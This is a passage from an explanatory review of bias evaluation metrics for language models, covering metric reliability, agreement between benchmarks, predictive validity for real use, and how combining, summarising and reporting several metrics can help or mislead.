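The researchers repeated the test for two other kinds of workplace bias. For social class, the tools again did not agree on the ranking (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). The split by format also recurred and was stronger. Models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, while their free-form descriptions leaned mildly towards the stereotype.

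For age, W was 0.32 (p = 0.012), but refusals and unusable answers had reduced the panel to seven models, and the result was no longer significant when Guey and colleagues left out the tools that barely distinguished between models. The format split did not hold for age either. In the Hiring test, models preferred younger candidates, in line with the stereotype.

The study has several other limits. Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten tools and did not check their versions against the published results. BiasLab is their own tool, and they wrote the Hiring test for this study. For BOLD and Reference Letters, they used word lists in place of the original classifiers, so a poor result for those two is weak evidence about the original metrics. They set the temperature to zero, so they did not test how much a model's free text varies. The prompts were all in English, and the models in the panel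 are older than the leading models of late 2026.

### Evidence from other panels

*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* made a smaller comparison in 2025, before Guey and colleagues presented theirs as the first of its kind. It ranked five models with BBQ questions, a judge model and a sentiment metric, using the same list of nationalities for all three. The rankings differed considerably. For instance, Flan-T5-XL ranked first for gender fairness with the judge model and last with the sentiment metric. With only five models, a reversal like this could easily be due to chance, and the researchers compared the rankings by eye.

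One of its examples suggests that part of the disagreement came from poor scoring. When the prompt asked why men are obsessed with sports, the judge rated Flan-T5-XL's output, "They are competitive", as unbiased. It rated a Llama model's output as biased, although that output described the obsession as a complex phenomenon with historical and social causes. The word "obsession", which came from the question, may have triggered the biased rating.

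A study of many more models gives firmer evidence that bias benchmarks rank models differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 ability and safety benchmarks on 53 models and kept the 48 that could rank the models reliably. Correlations between the rankings from different bias benchmarks were often near or below zero. Safety benchmarks agreed with each other less than ability benchmarks did, both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so the weaker agreement is not just a feature of old models.

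The rankings depended more on a benchmark's design than on the group it concerned. They were more alike for different groups within one benchmark than for the same group across benchmarks (for example, BBQ's gender questions and another benchmark's gender questions). Across ability and safety benchmarks together, shared use of a judge model for scoring predicted similar rankings better than a shared topic did. This is an example of metrics agreeing because they use the same method.

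Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. If a new model scores higher on BBQ, better reasoning may be part of the cause.

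Most of these bias benchmarks use fixed answers, and BOLD was excluded because the models' scores on it were too similar. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) compares fixed answers with free text. Both formats start with a situation that leaves a question open, but the model picks an answer in one and continues the text in the other. The two bias scores had no detectable relationship in English and a slightly negative one in Korean. A multiple-choice score is therefore a poor substitute for testing free text.

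### Whether metrics move together when a model changes

Evaluators can also test agreement by changing a model and checking whether its scores move in the same direction. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. They tested four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, in seven compressed versions each. The contrast between metrics was especially clear when they compressed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits:

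| Measure | Original | Compressed | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical sentences preferred on RedditBias (ideal: 50%) | 73.4% | 66.7% | Less bias |
| Bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions (ideal: 0) | 3.8 | 13.0 | More bias |
| Toxic texts on BOLD | 88.9% | 52.4% | Less toxicity |
| Sentiment on BOLD (from −100 to 100) | 74.3 | 66.0 | Less positive |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.1% | 42.6% | Less capable |

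Compression made the model appear fairer on RedditBias but more biased on BBQ. The RedditBias score depends on which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that compression had made both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences less probable, and they conclude that the model had become less certain rather than less biased.

The toxicity test required the models to produce toxic content about a group, which helps explain why the original figure was so high. Compression made toxic text rarer overall, but the differences between groups changed little. A metric that counts toxic texts would therefore show a large improvement, while one that compares groups would show almost none.

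The effects varied by model, and the same compression left Qwen2.5-14B's BBQ score unchanged at 2.2. The study used greedy decoding and a single run, and the strongest compression also damaged the models' general abilities. Even so, the RedditBias result shows that a score can improve for a reason unrelated to fairness.

Training a model to be less biased can also move two metrics in opposite directions. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compared two metrics built on the same list of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, so any disagreement between them can't come from covering different groups or stereotypes. One metric checks whether a model assigns a stereotype a higher probability in a sentence about an LGBTQ+ person than in the same sentence about a straight or cisgender person. The other uses entailment, which means that one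 sentence follows from another. For instance, it checks whether the model rates "Riley is just confused" as more likely to follow from "Riley is nonbinary" than from "Riley is cisgender".

Felkner and colleagues tested nine small, older models before and after extra training on tweets from the LGBTQ+ community. The probability score fell in all nine, but the entailment score rose in three. In GPT-2 Medium, the probability score fell from 55.8% to 38.7%, while the entailment score rose from 59.9% to 72.4%. The ideal for both is 50%. A developer who checked only the probability score would have missed the rise in the entailment score.

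This disagreement may also be partly noise. Felkner and colleagues tried eight formulas for turning the entailment results into a bias score. All eight used the same model outputs, but one formula's scores accounted for more than half of the variation in the other's in only 5 of the 28 pairs.

### A defect or a reason to use several metrics

*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023) suggests that when benchmarks for the same bias disagree, either the experimental set-up is wrong or imprecise, or the benchmarks measure different constructs. A faulty set-up should be fixed, but a difference in constructs is a reason to use several metrics, because each one detects something the others miss.

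Desai and colleagues use the Apgar score, which doctors use to check the health of newborn babies, to illustrate the case that bias metrics measure different constructs. The score combines five signs, including heart rate and breathing. A weak correlation between these signs would not make any of them a bad measure, and a doctor who checked only one could miss a serious problem. Bias may be similar, since the stereotypes in a model's stories and its preferences in hiring can harm people in different ways.

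A low correlation between two bias metrics could mean that one of them does not work, rather than that they measure different kinds of bias. Doctors can check that a heart monitor measures heart rate correctly, but many bias metrics have never been checked in an equivalent way. For example, the toxicity tools that disagreed about the same BOLD texts did so because of an error, not because they measured different kinds of bias.

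When metrics disagree in a pattern that appears in independent studies, the better explanation is that they measure different constructs. The split between free descriptions and forced choices partly meets this standard, since it appeared for both gender and social class. But the direction of gender bias also varied between benchmarks in the comparative tests by Marcuzzi and colleagues, which all used forced choices, so format cannot be the whole explanation. Whether any of these scores predict what models do in real tasks remains a separate question.

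Where the metrics are unreliable, disagreement supports neither explanation. The evaluator first needs more items. To raise a tool's reliability from r to a target t, the number of items has to grow by a factor of

k = t × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − t)).

Guey and colleagues estimate that to reach a reliability of 0.8 on their original ten models, Hiring would need about 38 items instead of 12, Marked Personas about 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These figures are rough because the reliabilities used to calculate them are very uncertain.

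## Whether scores predict bias in real use

Predictive validity is the extent to which a score predicts something outside the test. A bias metric has it if models with worse scores also write more biased stories, letters or advice in ordinary use. A metric can lack predictive validity even if it is reliable and agrees with other metrics.

To test whether a benchmark score predicts bias in real use (its predictive validity), a researcher has to measure bias in that use and compare it with the score, either across many models or before and after a change to one model. Agreement between metrics is not enough. Suppose a developer trains a model to give neutral answers to direct questions about stereotypes. Its scores on several question-and-answer benchmarks would improve, even if the job references it writes for women stayed as weak as before.

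### Bias inside a model and bias in its output

Early research compared internal metrics, which use a model's word vectors or probabilities, with output metrics, which use its performance on a task. The most common internal metric was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). One version measures whether male terms are closer than female terms to words about careers. For each gendered term w, it computes

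s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b),

where a stands for the career words and b for words about family. The WEAT score is the average s of the male terms minus that of the female terms, divided by the standard deviation of s.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word vectors more or less biased and built applications on each version. One application identified whom pronouns referred to, and the others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. If WEAT had predictive validity, its scores should have risen and fallen with the applications' bias. The correlation was moderately high in a few conditions but absent or negative in most.

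Later work suggests that mismatched test material explains part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT words taken from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns but still weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation between an internal metric and bias in an application fell to r² = 0.025 when the two used different datasets. Results also varied by metric. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), which tested five language models on a set of biographies, some internal metrics correlated strongly with the models' bias on the task and others less strongly.

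An internal metric can therefore predict an application's bias when the metric uses the application's own words or data. But an evaluator with that data can usually test the application directly.

### A newer internal metric

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, argue that an internal metric can have high predictive validity if it uses relative probabilities. To measure what a model associates with "man", RPAM gives it the text "These words are associated: man and" and reads off the model's raw score z for each word on a list, such as "math" and "poetry". The relative probability of word i is

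pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum covers only the words on the list. Suppose the model gives "math" a probability of 0.2% after "man" and 0.02% after "woman", and gives "poetry" 0.1% and 0.01%. The absolute figures suggest that "math" is ten times as closely associated with men. The relative probability of "math" is 67% in both cases, so RPAM finds no difference.

Hodel and colleagues tested whether RPAM scores predict a model's output. They used RPAM to estimate how strongly a model associates a word or a phrase from a film review with pleasantness or positivity. They then had the same model rate or classify the word or phrase, either in generated text or with a classifier. The table also shows how well people's ratings matched the models' output.

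| Model and task | Measure | RPAM against output | Human ratings against output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, rating words | Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, classifying film reviews | F1 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 trained on film reviews | F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

F1 measures accuracy, and random guessing would score 0.5 here, so RPAM predicted the output better than chance. But the human ratings, made without access to the models, predicted it at least as well. RPAM may mostly have detected which words are pleasant and which are unpleasant, and people and language models largely agree on that.

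The test also provides little evidence about social bias. Most of the words and phrases had nothing to do with social groups, and the test compared words within one model, so it does not show that a model with a stronger gender association writes more stereotypical stories. RPAM did reproduce ten associations known from psychology in all three models, including stereotypes about gender, race and age, but this compared the models with people, not with generated text. Hodel and colleagues also tuned the prompt wording on GPT-2 with some of the same human ratings they used for validation. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the Mistral models from 2023. RPAM also cannot test models whose owners do not release probabilities.

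### From associations to decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) directly tested whether social associations in newer models carry over into decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Given only a surname, eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first divided 100 points between levels of university prestige, and then between types of secondary school. On average, the models gave elite surnames 6 to 62 more high-status points than common ones.

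The same models then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. The surname on each file varied, but the evidence stayed the same. In five of the eight models, the difference between elite and common surnames was within 0.1 standard deviations, which counted as practically zero. Those five included Gemini, which had the strongest association, at 62 points.

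Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision bias was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the correlation alone can't show whether one predicts the other. The models also showed very little decision bias. The Gemini result is more useful, because an evaluator who inferred biased admissions from its 62 points would have been wrong. The same inference may be correct for open-ended requests, since each file contained four kinds of relevant evidence and a request for a story usually contains none.

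### Short tests and long texts

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether benchmark scores predict bias in the free text that models write in real use. Lum and colleagues call most standard benchmarks "trick tests", meaning contrived scenarios without the context of real use. In BBQ, for example, a model has to guess from almost no information whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, which few users would ever ask it to do. Lum and colleagues propose evaluations based on Realistic Use and Tangible Effects (RUTEd).

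Their short test gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. They compared it with three longer tasks on the same 40 occupations:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, up to 1,000 tokens long
- a persona, which is a short sketch of an imaginary user that designers use when planning a product
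- a paragraph for people learning English

They generated 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation, depending on the model, and classed each text as male or female by its pronouns. Let m and f be the male and female shares for an occupation, and let s and a be the shares that follow and contradict the stereotype. The three metrics are averages over all occupations:

neutrality = average of |m − f|

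skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

Two invented models show how these differ:

| Model | Nurses who are women | Engineers who are women | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Both models are equally far from an even split, but A follows stereotypes and B writes mostly about women.

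Lum and colleagues could run the short test on seven models, three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Flan-PaLM. These are the rank correlations between the short test and each longer task:

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Lum and colleagues also checked whether choosing a model by its score on the short test would pick out the least biased of the seven. It did not in any of the nine comparisons.

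These results provide no evidence that the short test predicts bias in longer texts, but they cannot rule it out. With seven models, the 95% interval around even the highest correlation, 0.57, runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. If the nine comparisons were independent, random choices would also have had about a one in four chance of missing every time. Lum and colleagues also treated the model with the lowest skew as the least biased, so a model that made every character female would have come first. The neutrality results do not have this problem, and their correlations were all close to zero or negative.

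Scores on the longer tasks did not predict each other either. With GPT-4 and Mixtral added, the average rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may therefore produce unbalanced personas. The longer tasks did have one advantage over the short test, because their scores varied significantly less when the researchers reworded the prompts for the Llama-2 models.

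Lum and colleagues accept that their tasks are only a step towards real use. They wrote the prompts themselves and did not test whether the stories affected children's ideas about jobs. The study therefore shows more about whether a score carries over from one task to another than about whether it predicts harm.

### Real requests under different names

Researchers can also make a test realistic by starting from requests that people have actually sent. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, used 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT subscribers. First-person fairness means fairness towards the chatbot's user, such as an applicant who asks for help with a résumé. Someone the system describes or ranks, such as an applicant whose résumé an employer feeds into it, is a third person.

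ChatGPT can store users' names, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first message of each chat and had a model answer it as if the user had a different name. They left out later messages because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. They used 30 names to study gender and another 320 to study combinations of gender and race.

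As the scorer, GPT-4o received a request and two answers, but no information about which group had received which answer. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. When an earlier version of the instructions revealed the groups, GPT-4o labelled nearly any difference as harmful, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the groups.

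Answers vary by chance, so a single pair can look stereotypical even if the name had no effect. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" projects, and the model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the name. In 25% of pairs, the woman gets education and the man engineering, and in another 25% it is the other way round. The study therefore uses the net rate,

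H = (share of stereotypical pairs) − (share of reverse-stereotypical pairs),

which is 0 in this example.

| Requests | Models | Net rate of harmful gender stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of English chats | All six | Below 0.1% |
| Writing a story | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Above 2% |
| Any of the 66 tasks | The other five | Below 1% |

The rates were highest for open-ended tasks such as stories. An average over all chats obscures this difference because many requests, such as arithmetic, leave little room for stereotypes. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality between groups. They also tested four models before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) and found roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias as after it.

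The researchers protected privacy by using software to remove personal details from the chats, having GPT-4o rather than people read them, and publishing only totals and generic descriptions. Human raters checked GPT-4o's scoring on chats from two public datasets. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White users, so the results on race are less reliable. Outsiders cannot repeat the study on the private chats, but Eloundou and colleagues published instructions for running similar tests.

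Even this study's results depended on whether the researchers supplied names through ChatGPT's memory feature or through a profile that users can fill in. Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o mini's results from the two methods had a correlation of 0.94, but the rates of bias were about twice as high with memory. A test using only profiles would have correctly predicted which tasks had the most bias, but would have underestimated how much bias users with stored names encountered.

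The low rates also cover only bias triggered by a name. People from different groups may write differently and ask about different things, and swapping the name changes neither. All the prompts were in English, and the researchers could not determine how the differences in responses affected users.

### Reference letters

It is easier to see how bias in reference letters could harm people than how bias in bedtime stories could. In the 2024 version of their paper, Lum and colleagues named the reference-letter study *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* as the closest to the RUTEd ideal. That study found that letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca praised men and women differently, but both models are now old.

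When Guey and colleagues rebuilt the test for ten newer models, the letters for individual occupations often differed considerably by gender, but some differences favoured men and others favoured women, so they largely cancelled out within each model. Even with a realistic task, the test could not rank the models reliably when it used a word list to score the letters.

A different scorer might also find no bias in such letters. Eloundou and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 wrote cover letters and then graded them, and the grades showed no significant difference in quality between groups. Quality grades would not detect a difference in the kind of praise. None of these studies tested whether differences in the letters changed who got a job.

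### Whether realism matters more than the number of metrics

These findings support an objection to using many metrics. If none of several short tests predicts how a model writes stories, averaging their scores will not help, and an evaluator would do better to put the effort into one realistic task. Lum and colleagues recommend moving away from trick tests for this reason.

A realistic task still needs a scorer and a way to compare groups. Counting pronouns in bedtime stories shows how many of the future doctors are girls, but not whether the stories praise girls for kindness and boys for intelligence. The choice of comparison also matters, since the invented models A and B have the same neutrality score but very different stereotype scores.

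The OpenAI study illustrates the same point with real requests. Its quality scores did not differ between men and women, but its stereotype scores differed slightly. GPT-4o also looked for any consistent difference and found that stories for users with female names more often had a female main character. It chose the female user's story as the better match for that description in 52.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. An evaluator who measured only quality would have missed both the stereotypes and the difference in main characters. Whether that difference is a bias or a welcome adaptation depends on the evaluator's standard.

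A single realistic task also cannot represent all the others. The 66 tasks in the OpenAI study covered only about 30% of the prompts the researchers classified, and the near-zero correlations between stories, personas and exercises suggest that results do not transfer easily from one task to another.

Testing every use is often impractical, especially before the uses are known. Felkner and colleagues point out that developers choosing between several base models cannot easily turn each one into a finished product for testing. They recommend combining probability scores and entailment tests with tests of the finished application. Short tests can reveal problems early, but a good score is not evidence that the product will be fair. For instance, a teacher who wants a model to write English exercises would need to test it on exercises like the ones the class will use.

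## What combining several metrics does and does not fix

A teacher who tests a model on realistic English exercises still has to decide how to score them. In their 2021 survey, Sheng and colleagues recommend using several metrics at different granularities. Their argument depends on three claims:

- Every metric misses some biases.
- Metrics at different granularities miss different biases.
- A set of metrics therefore catches more biases than a single metric, and its result depends less on any one choice by the evaluator.

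There is strong evidence that every metric misses something. VADER missed nearly half of the texts that people considered negative, and the hurtful-word list behind HONEST lacks the feminine form of many Italian insults.

Choosing metrics at several granularities makes it more likely that they will miss different biases, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, word counts can separate kinds of praise that sentiment scores treat alike. But metrics at different granularities can also share a scorer and its mistakes, and two metrics at the same granularity can miss different biases if they use different word lists.

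Using several metrics can improve coverage and reduce error. A second metric improves coverage if it detects a kind of bias that the first misses. It reduces error if both metrics measure the same bias and their mistakes partly cancel out. Evaluators need to know which benefit they want, because metrics that are good for one may be useless for the other.

### Better coverage: who appears and how

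The best direct evidence for better coverage comes from *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B for biographies and personas of people in 63 occupations, using prompts that did not mention gender. A program then assigned each text a gender by counting pronouns and titles such as "Ms." and "Mr."

On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, and women's share was higher than in the US workforce. GPT-4o-mini wrote about women more often than the older GPT-3.5 did, even in many occupations where most workers are men, but the share of women barely changed for plumbers, carpenters, janitors and technicians. An evaluator who looked only at these shares might conclude that developers had fixed the underrepresentation of women in most occupations, or had overcorrected.

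Mickel and colleagues also compared the words in the texts. They used an adapted version of the *Marked Personas* method to find the words that set women's texts apart from men's within each occupation. They then generated texts with a specified gender and checked whether the same kind of wording appeared. If S is the set of words that mark women in the original texts, and F and M are the sets that mark women and men when the prompt specifies a gender, the score is

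Δ = d(S, F) − d(S, M).

Here d(S, F) is the average distance from each word in S to the most similar word in F, measured with word vectors. If d(S, F) is 0.2 and d(S, M) is 0.5, Δ is −0.3. A negative score means the model describes women much as it does when someone asks for a woman.

The scores for women and men differed significantly in all three models. Words about caring, empathy and appearance marked women's texts in more occupations than they marked men's. Contrary to stereotype, words about family marked men's texts more often. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, women's share rose, but on average the wording also became more typical of each gender. The newer model is therefore an improvement on one metric but not on the other.

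| What the evaluator measures | Finding | Likely conclusion from this metric alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts about women (distribution) | Women outnumber men on average | Women are well represented, or overrepresented |
| Words that set women's texts apart (word) | More words about caring, empathy and appearance | The models stereotype women |
| Sentiment (sentence) | Not tested, but words such as "compassionate" are positive | There is little or no bias against women |

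The last row is a prediction based on the very positive sentiment scores that Cheng and colleagues found for stereotyped descriptions. Both of the other rows are needed to conclude that readers will see stereotypes more often if a model writes about women more but still describes them in stereotyped ways. *More of the Same* warns that increasing representation alone may have this effect.

The study has some weaknesses. Its comparison of words leaves out occupations where one gender accounted for less than 10% of the texts, which are the most one-sided cases. In the first version of the paper, Mickel and colleagues sorted the words by hand into categories such as "empathy". In the later version, they grouped the words automatically, but someone still had to decide which groups were harmful.

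Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, using two metrics that both compare distributions. Ten models each wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men made up at least 80% in only 5. But the ranking of occupations from most male to most female resembled people's stereotypes.

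Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of occupations agree. It is the share of pairs of occupations that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.57 for GPT-4o, so about 78% of the pairs were in the same order. A model can therefore portray most engineers as women and still portray nurses as women more often.

Chen and colleagues also report that all ten models matched stereotypes more closely than they matched the real workforce. The differences in tau were small, from 0.03 to 0.12. The workforce data often combine several occupations, such as writers and authors, and this loss of detail may explain part of the difference.

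More metrics do not help if they all compare the same groups. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) studied personas from four models in 41 occupations and found that women were only modestly overrepresented on average. The distortions by race were larger. Compared with the US workforce, White workers were underrepresented by about 31 percentage points and Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17. An evaluator with ten gender metrics would have missed these racial distortions. A test of gender and US racial categories would also miss bias by religion and caste. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* found that in more than 7,200 stories about life in India, GPT-4 Turbo greatly overrepresented the dominant religious and caste groups relative to their share of the population.

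### When averaging reduces error

Suppose an evaluator has k metrics that all measure the same bias, and each metric's error has a variance of s². Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two metrics. The error of their average then has a variance of

s² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

This follows from adding up the errors. The variance of their sum includes k variances of s² and k × (k − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k². The table shows how much of the original variance remains:

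| Number of metrics | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Averaging three metrics with unrelated errors reduces the error variance by two thirds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three metrics reduces it by only 13%, about as much as 1.15 independent metrics would, and even an unlimited number of metrics would reduce it by just 20%.

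Bias metrics that share a prompt set, a sentiment tool or a judge model are likely to have correlated errors. The strength of that correlation is hard to estimate, because two metrics' scores can also agree when both metrics are right. To estimate it, an evaluator needs a better measure of the same bias, such as careful human ratings, and has to check whether the metrics differ from it in the same direction.

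Zayed and colleagues argue that evaluators could combine metrics for a more reliable assessment if the metrics were highly correlated. This is right if the metrics correlate because they measure the same bias, but not if they correlate because they share errors. High correlation is also a disadvantage when the goal is better coverage, because a metric that always agrees with another adds little information.

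Averaging doesn't reduce distortions that affect every measurement in the same way. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with height. The average of many ruler measurements approaches a person's true height only if the ruler is accurate on average. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would give a precise but exaggerated difference between the sexes.

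If a sentiment tool scores every text about women 0.1 too low, combining several metrics based on that tool will still make models look more negative about women than they are. The error is the same for every model, so it might not change their ranking, and an evaluator who checks only whether the metrics rank the models consistently could miss it.

A medical example in the same paper shows how this can cause harm. Some US hospitals selected patients for extra care using software that predicted how much their treatment would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so their treatment cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Three programs that predicted costs would probably have given similar results, and all three would have underestimated the needs of Black patients.

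### How a summary can hide the result

An evaluator with several metrics has to decide how to summarise their scores. In the following invented example, 0 means no difference between the genders, a positive score means bias in favour of men, and a negative score means bias in favour of women.

| Model | Who appears | Words of praise | Regard | Average | Average size, ignoring signs | Worst score |
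|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +0.7 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.7 |

Each model ranks first on one of the three summaries, so its developer could truthfully advertise it as the least biased. Model A has the best average because its two large biases cancel out. Model C has the smallest average bias when direction is ignored, and model B's worst score is better than the worst score of either other model.

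Scores also cancel out in real models, as they did in model A. In the study by Guey and colleagues, Kimi K2 scored +0.50 for its free descriptions of people and −0.66 for its hiring decisions, and its average over eight tools was −0.01. Averaged by country, US and Chinese models scored almost the same, at +0.03 and +0.02, but individual scores within those groups ranged from about −0.8 to +0.7.

Ignoring the signs prevents cancellation, but the evaluator still has to choose weights. If regard counts twice as much as the other metrics, model C's average size rises to 0.35 and the model falls from first place to last. Choosing equal weights is also a value judgement, because it implies that a 0.1 difference in who appears is as bad as a 0.1 difference in regard.

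Using the worst score across metrics makes sense when any serious bias is unacceptable. But adding metrics can only leave that score the same or make it worse, so a developer who tests more thoroughly will tend to report a worse result. The score also depends on a single metric, which may be the noisiest one.

A full profile, which lists every score, avoids these problems but doesn't show which model to choose. That choice should depend on the use. A company that wants job references might reject model C because of its regard score, while a publisher of children's stories might care more about who appears. Sheng and colleagues similarly distinguish absolute evaluations, which collapse inequalities into one score, from relative evaluations, which show the result for each group. They consider relative evaluations easier to connect to social concerns.

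### False alarms and selective reporting

Using more metrics also gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result. If a model has no bias and an evaluator runs 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

If a model is unbiased and an evaluation runs 12 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%. The chance is usually lower if the tests are positively correlated. One solution is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it from 5% to 0.42% for each test. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real biases harder to detect. A test that had an 80% chance of detecting a certain bias would now have only about a 47% chance. Adding weak metrics can therefore make an evaluation less sensitive to the biases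 that its good metrics measure.

A developer could also publish only the most flattering results. Suppose two models are equally biased and the developer of one compares them on 12 independent metrics. There is a 26% chance that at least one metric shows a significant advantage for the developer's model. A reader who sees only that metric cannot know about the other 11.

A researcher can report selectively without being dishonest, for example by dropping a metric because its results look implausible while keeping another with the same flaws because its results look sensible. Using several metrics makes the conclusion depend less on the choice of any one metric only if the researcher reports all of them.

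### Reporting that makes the choices visible

The simplest protection is to choose the metrics, prompts, settings and summary before seeing any results. Guey and colleagues did part of this by setting the rules for converting each tool's output to a common scale before they scored the models. They also repeated the ranking analysis without their own tool, BiasLab.

Akyürek and colleagues propose reporting results in a grid. Each row is a combination of a prompt set and decoding settings, and each column is a metric calculated with a particular tool. Another column holds human ratings of a sample of the texts. A new prompt set adds rows, and a new metric adds a column. Researchers testing a way to reduce bias fill in the grid before and after applying it.

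Their GPT-3 example has two prompt sets, four combinations of temperature and length, and five columns of automatic scores. Readers can see from the full grid that Detoxify and Perspective API disagreed about the gender gap on BOLD but agreed on HONEST, which an average would have hidden.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly, since five temperatures, five lengths and three prompt sets already give 75. Akyürek and colleagues suggest selecting plausible combinations that are representative of the intended use. For a chatbot, that could mean the settings its users get, plus one or two others to check whether the result changes.

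A grid of metrics doesn't by itself prevent chance results. The GPT-3 example has 40 automatic scores, and 40 independent tests of an unbiased model at the 5% significance level would produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time. The real figure would be lower because several tools score the same texts, but each score still needs a confidence interval. Before testing, the evaluator should also name the one or two comparisons that matter most and treat the rest as exploratory.

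The human column should show agreement separately for each group. People should also read some of the texts on which the tools disagree most, because these are most likely to reveal a faulty tool.

Refusals should be reported as a separate outcome, "declined", as Guey and colleagues recommend. In their study, Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly refused 83% of the hiring questions about age but only 8% of those about social class. Without these rates, it would be hard to use a bias score to compare how the model treats age and social class.

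### Defining the construct before choosing metrics

Researchers who draw on measurement theory, the study of how to measure things that can't be observed directly, would start with what fairness means before choosing metrics. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness metrics are really disputes about that meaning. Choosing the best formula for a given idea of fairness is a technical question, but choosing which idea to use is a question of values, and expressing it as mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

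Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this view to generative AI. They describe four levels:

1. The background concept is the broad idea, with all its competing meanings, such as text that demeans social groups.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the idea to things an evaluator can observe. For demeaning text, it might name three groups and a set of patterns, such as comparing people to animals or diseases.
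3. The measurement instruments are the tools and procedures, including the classifiers, the instructions for human annotators and the rule for combining scores.
4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

Wallach and colleagues say that researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instruments. Two popular bias benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only general definitions of a stereotype, so the crowd workers who helped create them had to use their own judgement on questions such as whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype.

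This approach changes which metrics an evaluator would choose. Suppose the concern is that a model's job references make women seem less competent than equally qualified men. The evaluator might define the bias as fewer mentions of achievements and weaker recommendations, and would then need a metric for each. They would leave out overall sentiment, because a letter can have a warm tone but recommend the candidate weakly. An evaluator following only the 2021 recommendation might have included sentiment just to have a sentence-level metric.

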